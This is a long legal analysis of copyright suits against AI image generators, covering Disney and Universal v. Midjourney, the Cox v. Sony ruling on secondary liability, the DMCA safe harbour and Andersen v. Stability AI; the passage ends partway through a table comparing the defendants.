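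Much of the fair use analysis depends on whose purpose counts. If users make the pictures, their reasons matter, and some will have good ones. If Midjourney makes them, the relevant purpose is probably its own, to supply paying customers with whatever they request. A commercial copy shop lost a similar argument in 1996, when a federal appeals court in Ohio refused to let it rely on the educational aims of the students who bought its photocopied course readers. Midjourney's best fair use arguments therefore rest on the same premise as its position on liability, that users do the copying.

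Since *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a parody has had a strong claim to fair use if it comments on the work it copies. A picture of Elsa buried in plastic princess merchandise might qualify. A picture of Elsa as a landlord who won't fix the heating uses her to joke about landlords, which is a weaker reason to copy her. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit rejected a fair use defence for a book that combined Dr. Seuss's drawings with *Star Trek*, because the book did not comment on Dr. Seuss.

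The examples in the complaint also vary in whether they contain any comment. The picture "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" contains no visible comment. But the studios also reproduce pictures that Midjourney's users posted on Reddit under titles such as "Institutionalization of minions" and "The Life of Shrek Beyond the Swamp", and those users may well have had a joke or a story in mind. No general exemption covers fan art, though studios often tolerate it. A court would have to judge each picture on its own facts.

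The second and third factors mostly favour the studios. Their characters are highly creative, and courts protect fiction more strongly than factual work. An output that shows a recognisable Darth Vader also copies nearly all of his visual design. Midjourney says that only a small fraction of its billions of training images may contain frames from the studios' films. That may help it defend the training, but it has little to do with how much of Darth Vader appears in an output. A parodist may take enough to make the target recognisable, so the third factor partly depends on the first.

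Evidence will probably matter most on the question of market harm. Disney and Universal allege that Midjourney undercuts companies that pay for licences and accept restrictions on how they use the characters. Midjourney replies that the studios have identified no harm. Courts consider harm to the market for the original work and to the markets for posters, colouring books and other adaptations that an owner would normally license. A generated picture of Elsa could replace some of those products, though it won't replace watching *Frozen*. Neither side has yet had to prove how often such replacement happens.

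A licence for AI pictures of the characters would help the studios on this point. In December 2025 Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year agreement that would have let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make short clips with more than 200 Disney characters. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. But in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the deal with Disney reportedly fell through.

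This market seems to have been at least likely to develop, since a leading AI company had agreed to terms and the deal ended for reasons unrelated to the value of the characters. Midjourney could still argue that the deal's collapse shows the market never existed. Because an owner can always claim to have lost the fee for the disputed use, courts usually count only markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Licensing cartoon characters for pictures is a well-established traditional market, which makes the studios' argument stronger for outputs than for training.

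### What each side must hand over

Midjourney asked for information about how the studios use AI themselves and for every prompt their lawyers had tried on Midjourney, including those left out of the complaint. Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin, who handles evidence disputes in the case, mostly refused these requests on June 15, 2026.

Law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog post *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) explains the reasoning in detail. Midjourney argued that if the studios build similar models, they concede that such models produce something new and useful. Richlin answered that fair use concerns what the defendant did with the works, and that courts consistently reject the defence that everybody else is doing it. Midjourney also pleaded "unclean hands", a defence based on the claimant's misconduct. It rarely succeeds, and it requires serious misconduct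 that relates directly to the claim and has injured the defendant.

The studios must still produce documents sufficient to show where they approved AI-generated images or video that feature the works in question and are intended for consumers. Richlin thought these documents could bear on market harm. The studios must also produce documents on how they developed or trained AI tools to make such images or video, including the training datasets. The order does not cover AI tools that they use only internally.

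Midjourney asked for a review on June 29, arguing that evidence of the studios training models on other people's works would be "powerful evidence that the relevant industry considers such conduct to be fair use" (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, had earlier called Midjourney's requests a "fishing expedition". When Grant wrote in July, it was unclear when the court would rule.

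Midjourney's point about internal tools is reasonable when applied to training. A studio that trains a model on unlicensed pictures to draft storyboards would be doing something close to what it accuses Midjourney of, even if consumers never see the results. But the point helps Midjourney little in defending its outputs, because a private storyboard affects the market for Shrek differently from a picture sold to a subscriber.

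The ruling on unused prompts matters more for the evidence about outputs. The studios must disclose the prompts behind the pictures in their complaints and the other pictures Midjourney generated alongside them. They can withhold their other prompts, whatever those produced. Richlin treated these as work product, meaning material lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, because the choice of examples reveals the lawyers' thinking.

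The complaint does not show how typical its examples are. The prompt "superhero fight scene" may produce Spider-Man in half of all attempts or in one of five hundred. OpenAI raised a similar objection when *The New York Times* sued it with 100 examples of copied articles, saying that the newspaper had needed extraordinary methods to obtain them. The rate is relevant to how large the infringement is, whether Midjourney acted wilfully and what an injunction should require, although a low rate would not make a particular picture of Spider-Man lawful. Tushnet objects that the ruling makes it harder to examine how difficult it was to get an infringing picture and whether any guardrails worked.

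Richlin answered that the lawyers' prompts matter little compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works. The parties were finalising a method for sampling those subscriber prompts. Midjourney can also search its own records for prompts that the studios' lawyers submitted. A sample of real use should be better evidence than examples chosen by either side. But if the parties find the prompts by searching for characters' names, the sample will miss requests such as "animated toys", which are the best evidence of whether the system produces protected characters when users don't name them.

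The training data could help fill that gap. The copies that Midjourney must hand over under the September 2026 order will go into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control and Midjourney cannot access, according to PayAuthors. Midjourney must also supply an inventory, and the studios may question under oath the person who certifies the copies. The two sides share the cost. The studios' experts will be able to count the pictures of Spider-Man in the datasets and read their captions. If a large share of the pictures captioned "superhero" show Spider-Man, that would largely explain why he appeared in a fight scene when the prompt didn't name him.

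### Damages and an injunction

Disney and Universal ask for their losses and Midjourney's profits or, if they prefer, the maximum statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of losses or profits. Statutory damages ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, but the upper limit rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

Courts award statutory damages per work infringed, so a thousand pictures of Elsa would not produce a thousand awards. The lists attached to the complaint contain about 200 films, shorts and television episodes. At $150,000 each, they would total about $30 million, less than a sixth of the revenue that Midjourney admits for 2023. The total could be higher, because the studios describe the lists as representative examples and Warner's works are additional. It could also be lower, depending on whether a court decides that a picture of Darth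 Vader infringes one *Star Wars* film or every film and episode in which he appears.

To show wilfulness, the studios rely on letters they sent before suing. Disney's letter, dated November 4, 2024, lists characters that Midjourney was allegedly reproducing. Midjourney says it received that letter on December 11 and Universal's just before the complaint, and admits it did not respond to either before the studios sued. It released a new version of its image model in April 2025. These facts make it hard for Midjourney to deny knowing about the studios' objections, but a company that honestly and reasonably believes its conduct is fair use may still not be acting wilfully.

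An injunction would probably affect Midjourney more than damages would. The studios want the court to stop Midjourney from copying and displaying their works, and from offering its image or video service without "appropriate copyright protection measures". To get a permanent injunction, they would have to win the case and show irreparable harm that money cannot adequately compensate. The judge would also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. Courts have applied this test since a 2006 Supreme Court decision in a patent case.

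The injunction would also need more specific wording. Federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, and "appropriate" measures could mean a short list of banned names or a scan of every picture. A strict filter would block some lawful uses, including parodies, so Midjourney could reasonably ask for a narrower order. It would have more trouble arguing that it cannot filter at all, since it admits that it has the right and ability to moderate users' prompts.

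### MiniMax and the timetable

The three studio groups brought a similar suit in September 2025 against MiniMax, a Chinese company whose Hailuo AI service generates images and video. They allege that MiniMax advertised the service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used their characters to promote it. In May 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, finding the claims clearly plausible at that stage, according to Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al* (2025).

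That ruling does not bind Kronstadt, but it helps the studios. Midjourney answered Disney and Universal's complaint instead of moving to dismiss it, so no judge has ruled on whether the complaint's allegations are enough to support a claim. The studios can now cite a court that accepted comparable allegations about outputs as the basis of a claim.

Judge Kronstadt gave the parties in the Midjourney case until August 19, 2026, to try private mediation, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt order for Disney v. Midjourney to private mediation* (2025). The case was still going in October, and the court had not ruled on Midjourney's motion on contributory infringement.

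## Cox v. Sony: whether the company or the user is liable

Midjourney says its subscribers make the pictures of Elsa and Darth Vader, while the studios say Midjourney does. American law gives a copyright owner three ways to hold such a company liable. The owner can argue that the company made the copy itself (direct infringement), intended its service to help users infringe (contributory infringement), or profited from a user's infringement that it could have stopped (vicarious liability).

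The Supreme Court sharply narrowed contributory infringement on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case about internet access and pirated music. Copyright owners have since dropped contributory infringement claims against OpenAI and Anthropic, and Midjourney has asked the court to reject the studios' claim. The decision did not change the law on direct infringement, so it now matters even more whether the company or the user is considered to have made the image.

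### Who makes the picture?

Direct infringement requires no intent, but the infringer must have caused the copy, a requirement called volitional conduct. Courts developed this rule in disputes over automated systems. Without it, everyone who owns a copying machine could be liable for the copies other people make on it.

In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually known as *Cablevision*, a cable company let customers record programmes on its central servers instead of on a box at home. The Second Circuit decided that the customers made the recordings. It contrasted asking a copy shop's employee to copy something with giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically. Cablevision limited what customers could record by choosing the channels, but the court did not think this gave the company enough control over any particular copy.

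The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017). Giganews ran servers for Usenet, a network of discussion groups where people had posted Perfect 10's pornographic photographs. The servers automatically stored and passed on whatever users posted, so Giganews had not directly infringed.

*American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) reached the opposite result. Aereo assigned each subscriber a tiny antenna, which picked up a television broadcast when the subscriber chose a programme. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that Aereo itself publicly performed the programmes, mainly because its service closely resembled cable television. Justice Scalia dissented because Aereo's subscribers chose what to watch. He contrasted a copy shop, whose customers decide what to copy, with a video-on-demand service, which picks the films it offers. The Ninth Circuit decided in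 *Giganews* that *Aereo* had not abolished the volitional conduct rule. Because *Aereo* concerned public performance, it may matter more for generated video than for still pictures.

*Cablevision* is a good precedent for Midjourney. When the user in the running example types "Elsa", the software generates the picture without any employee seeing the request or deciding to make that picture.

The studios can answer that the user contributes very little of what copyright protects. A Cablevision customer chose an existing programme, and a Usenet user already had the photograph. Someone who types "Elsa" supplies only a name, and the system supplies the face, the braid and the gown. If the user had sent that name to an illustrator, the illustrator would clearly have made the copy. Midjourney also chose its training data, so it somewhat resembles Scalia's video-on-demand service. Midjourney could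 reply that it never picked Elsa out of billions of pictures, and that choosing channels didn't make Cablevision liable.

The two sides' arguments may be compatible. The *Cablevision* judges left open whether a company could contribute so much to a copy that it would be directly liable even if someone else made it. A company that runs an image generator is a strong candidate for this kind of liability, since the generator contributes nearly everything visible in the picture. On that view, both Midjourney and the user could be direct infringers when the prompt is "Elsa".

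The "ice queen" prompt is harder to fit into *Cablevision*. If whoever presses the button makes the copy, the user directly infringes the copyright in Elsa, a character they never requested. If the user did too little to count as the cause, and the company is not directly liable because its system is automatic, then no one is directly liable for the picture. A court would probably want to avoid both results, and holding the company liable is the obvious way to do so.

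### From the video recorder to file-sharing

If the user alone is the direct infringer, the studios need secondary liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Copyright Act has no explicit standard for secondary liability. Courts built the rules from general legal principles and patent law.

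In the first big case under the current Act, Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, arguing that its buyers infringed by taping television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984 by five votes to four. It held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial noninfringing uses. Recording a programme to watch later was such a use. Some copyright owners, including the children's presenter Mr. Rogers, did not object to it, and the Court considered it fair use even when the owner did object.

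Grokster and StreamCast, which distributed file-sharing software, relied on this rule two decades later. People could use the software lawfully, though most used it to swap copyrighted music and films. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a company is nevertheless liable for inducement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement and shows that aim through clear statements or other active steps. The two companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that the courts had effectively shut down. They had not developed filters, and their advertising income grew with use of the software. The Court added that a lack of filters would not have been enough by itself.

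Lower courts had meanwhile been applying a broader test, under which a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, by the law professor Tyler Ochoa, traces this test to a 1971 Second Circuit decision. In the Ninth Circuit's version for computer systems, a company was liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available on its system, could take simple measures to prevent further damage, and carried on regardless. This test would have helped the studios because they sent Midjourney letters before suing.

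### What the Supreme Court decided in *Cox*

In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite warnings and could end in disconnection. Ochoa recounts that Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement in those two years, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

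The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, rejected the finding of vicarious liability but upheld the finding of contributory infringement. It reasoned that Cox had kept serving customers it knew were infringing, because it didn't want to lose their fees.

All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent in only two ways. Either the provider induced the infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or it offered a service "tailored to that infringement", meaning one without substantial or commercially significant noninfringing uses. Cox had done neither, since it had discouraged infringement, though feebly,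 and internet access has many lawful uses.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed liability unnecessarily. Sotomayor would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, which require an intent to help someone do wrong. A court can sometimes infer that intent if the helper knew the wrong was substantially certain to follow. Cox did not know enough, because each infringement notice identified only an internet connection, which anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password could have used.

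Unlike Cox, Midjourney receives the word "Elsa" from a particular account and produces the picture itself, so it could inspect both before the user sees the result. Under Sotomayor's approach, this might help the studios show intent, although Midjourney could still say it doesn't know what the user plans to do with the picture. Under Thomas's rule, knowing what the user typed and what the picture shows doesn't establish contributory liability.

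Ochoa criticises the majority for overlooking a related difference between products and services. Sony had no further involvement with a video recorder after selling it, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can end it. An image generator is an even clearer example of such a relationship than internet access, because the provider takes part in making every picture.

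In the running example, the studios seem unable to show that Midjourney is "tailored" to infringement, because it can also draw mountain landscapes, furniture and newly invented characters, which are plainly substantial noninfringing uses. They therefore have to prove inducement. An advertisement that showed Elsa and invited people to make their own version would be strong evidence. The lack of a filter for her name would help their case only alongside other evidence, as in *Grokster*.

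A copyright owner may have more success by targeting one feature of a service. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a suit against the chip company NVIDIA over a toolkit for training language models. The toolkit allegedly included small programs that found and downloaded a dataset containing the claimants' books. NVIDIA compared its toolkit to Cox's internet service, but the court let the contributory infringement claim proceed because of those programs. An image service with a menu of ready-made prompts for Disney princesses might have a similar problem, even if the rest of the service were acceptable.

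The logo in the corner may fall under a different rule. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that a supplier is liable for contributing to trademark infringement if it continues to supply someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa notes that this is almost the same as the copyright standard the Court has now rejected, and expects defendants to challenge the trademark rule. Until a challenge succeeds, a provider that ignores a customer selling prints with a studio's logo may be more exposed to a contributory claim over the logo than to one over Elsa.

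### The AI cases since *Cox*

The change is easiest to see in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In October 2025, Judge Eumi Lee let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic was contributorily and vicariously liable when users obtained song lyrics. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, Lee found it plausible that Anthropic knew of specific infringements because its guardrails analysed prompts and answers.

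This reasoning put a careful company at a disadvantage, because checking for infringement created evidence that the company knew about it. After *Cox*, that knowledge would not be enough for contributory liability, and a guardrail would more naturally suggest that the company did not want people to infringe.

The publishers dropped both secondary claims on April 20, 2026, in Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026). "With prejudice" means they cannot bring those claims again. They kept their claim for direct infringement and another about the removal of copyright information. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *On same day Anthropic’s summary judgment motion is due* (2026) suggests that *Cox* might be the reason. *Cox* probably explains why they dropped the contributory claim, but it doesn't explain why they also dropped the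 vicarious claim, since the Supreme Court had not addressed vicarious liability.

OpenAI used *Cox* against *The New York Times* and other publishers whose articles ChatGPT had allegedly reproduced. Judge Sidney Stein had let their contributory infringement claims proceed in April 2025. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that he cited more than 100 pages of example outputs and allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users. OpenAI asked for judgment on the contributory claim in June 2026, and the *Times* abandoned it within weeks.

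OpenAI got the dismissal it wanted without a ruling on its argument. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes the order, in which Stein denied the motion as moot because the newspapers had already agreed to the dismissal. Stein dismissed with prejudice their claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement. He also refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new contributory theories against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints so late. Stein therefore did not have to decide how *Cox* applies to a system that writes or draws the disputed material itself.

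Judge Kronstadt may have to decide this question in the Midjourney case. In its July 2026 motion for judgment, Midjourney argued that the studios do not allege the affirmative encouragement that inducement requires, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios replied in August that their complaints are full of allegations of intent and that the motion does not address vicarious liability, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney answered later that month that the studios were relying on unreasonable inferences and on other people's conduct. PayAuthors listed the motion as still pending in mid-October 2026.

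On such a motion, the judge must accept the studios' factual allegations. The most useful ones concern Midjourney's own behaviour. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* notes Warner's allegations that Midjourney used Warner's characters in promotional materials and that the "Explore" page encourages subscribers to generate more. Promotion with a studio's characters is close to what the Court condemned in *Grokster*. The "Explore" page, a gallery of other subscribers' pictures, is weaker evidence, because Midjourney can say it shows what people made without urging anyone to copy it. The studios' allegations seem strong enough that either side could win, although the words "clear" and "affirmative", which Midjourney emphasises, set a demanding standard.

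Two months after *Cox*, a court let the studios' suit against MiniMax go ahead, Law360 reported. A judge also found in 2024 that artists had a plausible inducement claim against Stability AI, but that was before the Supreme Court's decision.

### Vicarious liability after *Cox*

Vicarious liability began with employers and later spread to businesses such as dance halls, whose owners profited when bands played music without permission. A defendant is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and benefits financially from the infringement, even if it neither knows about the infringement nor intends it. Napster faced this liability partly because it could search its index for infringing recordings and block the people sharing them.

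The Supreme Court declined to review this part of the *Cox* litigation, so the existing rules still apply. Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely on them more. But he thinks the Court's reluctance to expand secondary liability should make judges cautious about expanding it against internet access providers.

Midjourney would struggle to deny control over the user who types "Elsa", because it admits it can moderate prompts. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the studios also point to Midjourney's ability to leave their works out of the training data.

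Financial benefit is more open to dispute. The Fourth Circuit rejected vicarious liability in *Cox* because subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online. Evidence that heavy infringers bought faster connections didn't change the result, since people also want speed for lawful streaming and games. Midjourney can similarly argue that subscribers pay the same whether they generate images of Elsa or of a mountain. In *Giganews*, the Ninth Circuit required a link between the company's profit and infringement of the claimant's own works. Disney would therefore need evidence that people subscribe at least partly to make pictures of its characters, and general evidence that subscribers like famous characters might not be enough.

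The planned sample of subscribers' prompts could provide that evidence. If many subscribers regularly generate Disney characters, a jury could infer that the characters attract customers. The inference is much weaker if most generate Elsa once and then spend the year using the service for unrelated work, such as kitchen design. Judge Lee had an easier question in the Anthropic case, because the publishers alleged that Anthropic was paid for each request and again for each answer. An image service that charges per picture would be more exposed on this point than one that charges a monthly fee.

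### Why the studios put direct infringement first

Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* explains that the studios accuse Midjourney of direct infringement for making the pictures itself, and plead secondary infringement in case the court decides that users are the "volitional actors". Leading with the direct claim made sense even before *Cox*, because it avoids any argument about Midjourney's intentions and doesn't depend on how its subscription fees work.

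A secondary claim also requires a user who infringed. If the person who typed "Elsa" was making a parody and has a good fair use defence, Midjourney cannot be secondarily liable for that use. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling, Judge Lee initially dismissed the secondary claims against Anthropic in March 2025 because the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for their lyrics.

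Prompts typed by the studios' own investigators complicate the secondary claims. Midjourney has pleaded that Warner contributed to some of the pictures in Warner's complaint. Someone working for Disney presumably has Disney's permission to make a picture of Elsa, so it is hard to call that person an infringer. Pictures requested by ordinary subscribers are safer evidence for these claims.

### What the user risks

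A user who makes the Elsa picture and keeps it on a phone has a plausible fair use defence. The Betamax decision supports that defence, though it concerned programmes that viewers could already watch for free. The defence weakens if the user sells the picture or posts it to promote a business, and the user can hardly attribute those acts to the software.

A court may reduce statutory damages from the usual minimum of $750 per work to $200 if the infringer did not know, and had no reason to know, that the act was infringing. This could help someone who typed "ice queen" and had never seen *Frozen*, but someone who typed "Elsa" would find it difficult to argue. Copyright owners can also bring smaller claims before the Copyright Claims Board, a federal tribunal that can award up to $30,000 per case, although the accused person may opt out.

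A studio has little to gain from suing a teenager over one picture. Businesses that publish generated images are more attractive targets, as Alcon's suit against Tesla suggests. But record companies sued or threatened to sue about 35,000 people over file-sharing between 2003 and 2008. If the courts decide that users make the pictures and that *Cox* protects AI companies, some copyright owners may again conclude that they can sue only the users.

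### The safe harbour for user-posted material

Midjourney also relies on section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The part that protects websites such as YouTube covers infringement that results from storing material at a user's direction. To qualify, a company must remove material promptly when it receives a notice or otherwise learns of an infringement, and it must have a reasonable policy for terminating the accounts of repeat infringers. It does not have to search for infringements itself.

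If the user posts the Elsa picture on a social network, the network fits this description well. Midjourney's gallery may fit too, depending on how pictures get there and how Midjourney selects them. But the studios object that Midjourney makes the copy when it generates the picture, before there is anything to store.

A company also loses this protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Courts require more control than the power to delete a file, because every protected website has that power. An image generator's provider seems to have this additional control, because it can influence what users receive through training, filters and changes to the model. Midjourney could still dispute that it profits directly from the infringement.

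Failing to qualify for the safe harbour does not make a company liable. Sotomayor warned that the majority's rule would make the safe harbour obsolete, since internet providers would now face little contributory liability. Ochoa thinks websites that host material will still want it, because it also protects them from direct and vicarious claims, which *Cox* did not restrict. Midjourney has most reason to worry about direct and vicarious claims, but the safe harbour probably covers only its gallery.

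### Moving the cost by contract

Companies and users can agree on who will pay if a copyright owner sues, but their agreement does not bind the owner. Disney can sue Midjourney even if every subscriber has accepted full responsibility for the pictures. A clause that gives users ownership of their outputs cannot give them rights in Disney's character Elsa.

Consumer terms of service often make the user cover the cost of infringement. In its 2023 terms, Midjourney warned that if users knowingly infringed someone's rights and this cost the company money, it would collect that money from them. Such a term gives the company little protection if the user is a student facing a share of a multimillion-dollar judgment, but it may give more if the user is an advertising agency.

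Business customers can often get an indemnity, in which the provider agrees to defend them and pay certain judgments or settlements. Adobe, Getty Images, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all announced indemnities for some customers in 2023. Microsoft's applies only if customers keep its filters switched on, and providers commonly exclude people who set out to infringe. Google's cloud terms have also excluded trademark claims that result from using an output in trade.

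An agency that typed "Elsa" into such a service and put the picture on a billboard could therefore have no cover from the provider. If it typed "ice queen", left the filters on and did not know that the result resembled a Disney character, it would have a much better chance of making the provider pay for the copyright claim. The agency might still have to pay for any claim over the logo.

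## Andersen v. Stability AI: artistic style and the model as a copy

Sarah Andersen draws "Sarah's Scribbles", a black-and-white comic about a young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt. In late 2022 she wrote in *The New York Times* that typing her name into Stable Diffusion produced rough imitations of her comics. "I see a monster forming," she wrote, according to the law journal NYU JIPEL.

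On January 13, 2023, Andersen and two other artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in a federal court in San Francisco. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) describes the suit as the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. The three artists want to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, a group they put in the millions, but Judge William Orrick has not yet decided whether they may.

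Most of the artists in *Andersen* complain that the generators reproduce their style, whereas Disney can point to a specific character, Darth Vader, in one of Midjourney's pictures. Because copyright doesn't protect style, the artists have also argued that the model itself contains their works and, against Midjourney, that trademark law protects their names and the look of their art.

### Where style ends

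Copyright protects individual pictures but not the style in which they are made. Grzegorz Rutkowski, who joined the suit later, paints what the complaint calls "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style", a description that also fits many earlier painters. If a user asks for a besieged castle in Rutkowski's manner and gets a new composition, the user has probably taken nothing that Rutkowski owns, even if fans would guess that he painted it. He may lose commissions to such imitations, but lost work does not by itself prove infringement.

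The boundary is less clear when an imitator also copies specific choices from a picture. In 1976 *The New Yorker* published Saul Steinberg's cover showing the world as seen from Ninth Avenue, with a few detailed city blocks in front and everything beyond the Hudson River shrunk to almost nothing. A film studio later used a similar view, facing the other way, on the poster for *Moscow on the Hudson*. A federal judge in New York ruled for Steinberg in 1987 and called style "one ingredient of 'expression'". The poster had also repeated the arrangement of the scene, the childlike lettering and the details of individual buildings. The sketchy drawing style alone would probably not have been enough to establish infringement.

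Andersen has an advantage over Rutkowski here because she draws a recurring character. A generated comic that shows her woman in the striped shirt may copy a protected character, under the same test that applies to Elsa. A comic about a different person, with the same thin black line and gloomy humour, would copy only her style.

If the prompt "Sarah Andersen" reliably produces comics that look like Andersen's, the model has evidently learned to connect her name with a style. Her work was therefore probably in the training data, with her name in the captions. But the model could have learned the style from pictures whose copyright she never registered, or from other people's imitations labelled with her name. Showing that a particular output is substantially similar to a particular comic still requires comparing the two.

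### The claim that every output infringes

In their original complaint, the artists tried to avoid that comparison by arguing that Stable Diffusion builds every picture from its training images, so every output is a derivative work of all of them. Under this theory, a picture would infringe Andersen's copyright even if it looked nothing like her work.

The companies replied in April 2023 that the artists had failed to "identify a single allegedly infringing output image", according to The Express Tribune's *AI companies ask US court to dismiss artists' copyright lawsuit*. The complaint had made this reply easier by conceding that an output was generally unlikely to be a close match for any specific training image.

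On October 30, 2023, Orrick ruled on the companies' motions in the *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). He found it implausible that every training image was copyrighted, or that every output drew on one that was. The artists relied on a 2012 case in which the Ninth Circuit had said that substantial similarity is irrelevant when a claimant can prove direct copying. That case concerned unlicensed recorded and live music at a restaurant. Orrick answered that playing a whole song is plainly wholesale copying, whereas the artists had not yet explained how an output copies anything. He thought even a narrower version of the claim would probably need to allege something like substantial similarity, since a derivative work has to contain protected parts of the original.

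Cleary Gottlieb (2023), the law firm that represents Midjourney, summarised the ruling as holding that outputs are not derivative works unless they are substantially similar to someone's protected work. Orrick was more cautious, writing that he was "not convinced" the claim could survive without allegations of substantial similarity. He let the artists amend the claim, partly because they had alleged that some outputs could pass as fakes of their work.

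He dismissed almost everything else too, mostly with permission to amend. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims for good because they had not registered their works, and Andersen could sue only over 16 registered collections. The only surviving claim was that Stability had directly infringed Andersen's copyright by copying her images to train the model.

### The model as a copy

The artists filed an amended complaint that added seven plaintiffs and a fourth defendant, Runway, which had worked on Stable Diffusion with Stability. They now used the outputs as evidence of what the model contains, and had mostly stopped arguing that the outputs themselves were infringements.

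The amended complaint made two claims about the trained model in addition to its claim about training. Under the "model theory", Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy or adaptation of the artists' works because the works remain in it in some form. The "distribution theory" depends entirely on the model theory and holds that a company that gives the model to the public also distributes the works.

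Orrick let both theories proceed in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 12. He reasoned that it did not matter at this stage whether the works existed in the model only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations". A film is the same film on a videotape or a disc. To support their claim that the model contained their works, the artists cited research in which Stable Diffusion had reproduced some training images, and outputs that imitated their work when users put their names in prompts. They also quoted Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, who had said that the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that can "recreate" any of them.

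Stability and Runway had not challenged the training claim this time, so the direct infringement claims against them would have continued whatever Orrick decided about the artists' other theories, and he wrote that he did not need to address those theories. Midjourney challenged the training claim, but Orrick found the artists' new allegations sufficient. He put off deciding whether the artists must eventually prove substantial similarity. In a footnote, he also left open whether they can treat the model as a derivative work.

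The artists' best argument comes from the Copyright Act's definition of a copy, which covers any physical object that holds a work and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with a machine. Like a model file, a JPEG is a list of numbers, and nobody can see a picture in it until software decodes them. If a model reproduces a particular painting whenever someone types the painting's caption, it is hard to explain why the JPEG contains the painting but the model does not, even if no single part of the model's file corresponds to the painting.

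The companies' best argument is that the model has memorised very few pictures. Its file is much too small to hold billions of images, despite what Mostaque said in an interview. DeviantArt pointed out that researchers who tested 350,000 of the most duplicated training images had obtained only 109 near-copies. Even if a model has memorised a much-repeated photograph, it has not necessarily memorised a Rutkowski painting. Stability AI's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2024) also disputes the idea that a model is an adaptation, quoting Judge Vince Chhabria, who had called the same argument "nonsensical" in the book authors' suit against Meta.

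Orrick distinguished the Meta case because it concerned text and because the plaintiffs there had not alleged that the model's outputs resembled their books. The second reason is more persuasive, because text and image models both consist of weights and either kind can memorise training data.

Both sides seem to be partly right. A model can plausibly contain copies of the pictures it has memorised, but probably not of most others. The artists would have to prove their theory one picture at a time, which is a serious problem in a class action. To approve a class for damages, Orrick must find that the questions its members share outweigh the individual ones, and the companies have said they will argue that they do not.

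The theory still matters because it would make a model unlawful whatever its users do with it. Everyone who downloaded the model would be making another infringing copy, and the Copyright Act allows a court to order infringing copies destroyed. A filter that stopped the model from showing the painting might not cure the infringement. The companies could still argue fair use, which Orrick has not yet considered. England's High Court rejected a comparable claim about Stable Diffusion's weights in 2025, but it applied a different statute, and its ruling does not bind him.

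### Four companies, four positions

All four defendants are linked to the same model, but they did different things with it. Its training data came from LAION, an organisation that published lists of links to billions of images on the web. The table shows what the artists allege and how each company has tried to set itself apart.

| Company | Alleged role | Its own argument |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Trained and released several versions of Stable Diffusion | It never encouraged anyone to infringe |
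| Runway | Helped train version 1.5, gave it away and used it in its own tools | The most damaging remarks came from Stability, not Runway |
| Midjourney | Trained its own models on LAION's images and also used Stable Diffusion | The artists cannot say which registered works it used |
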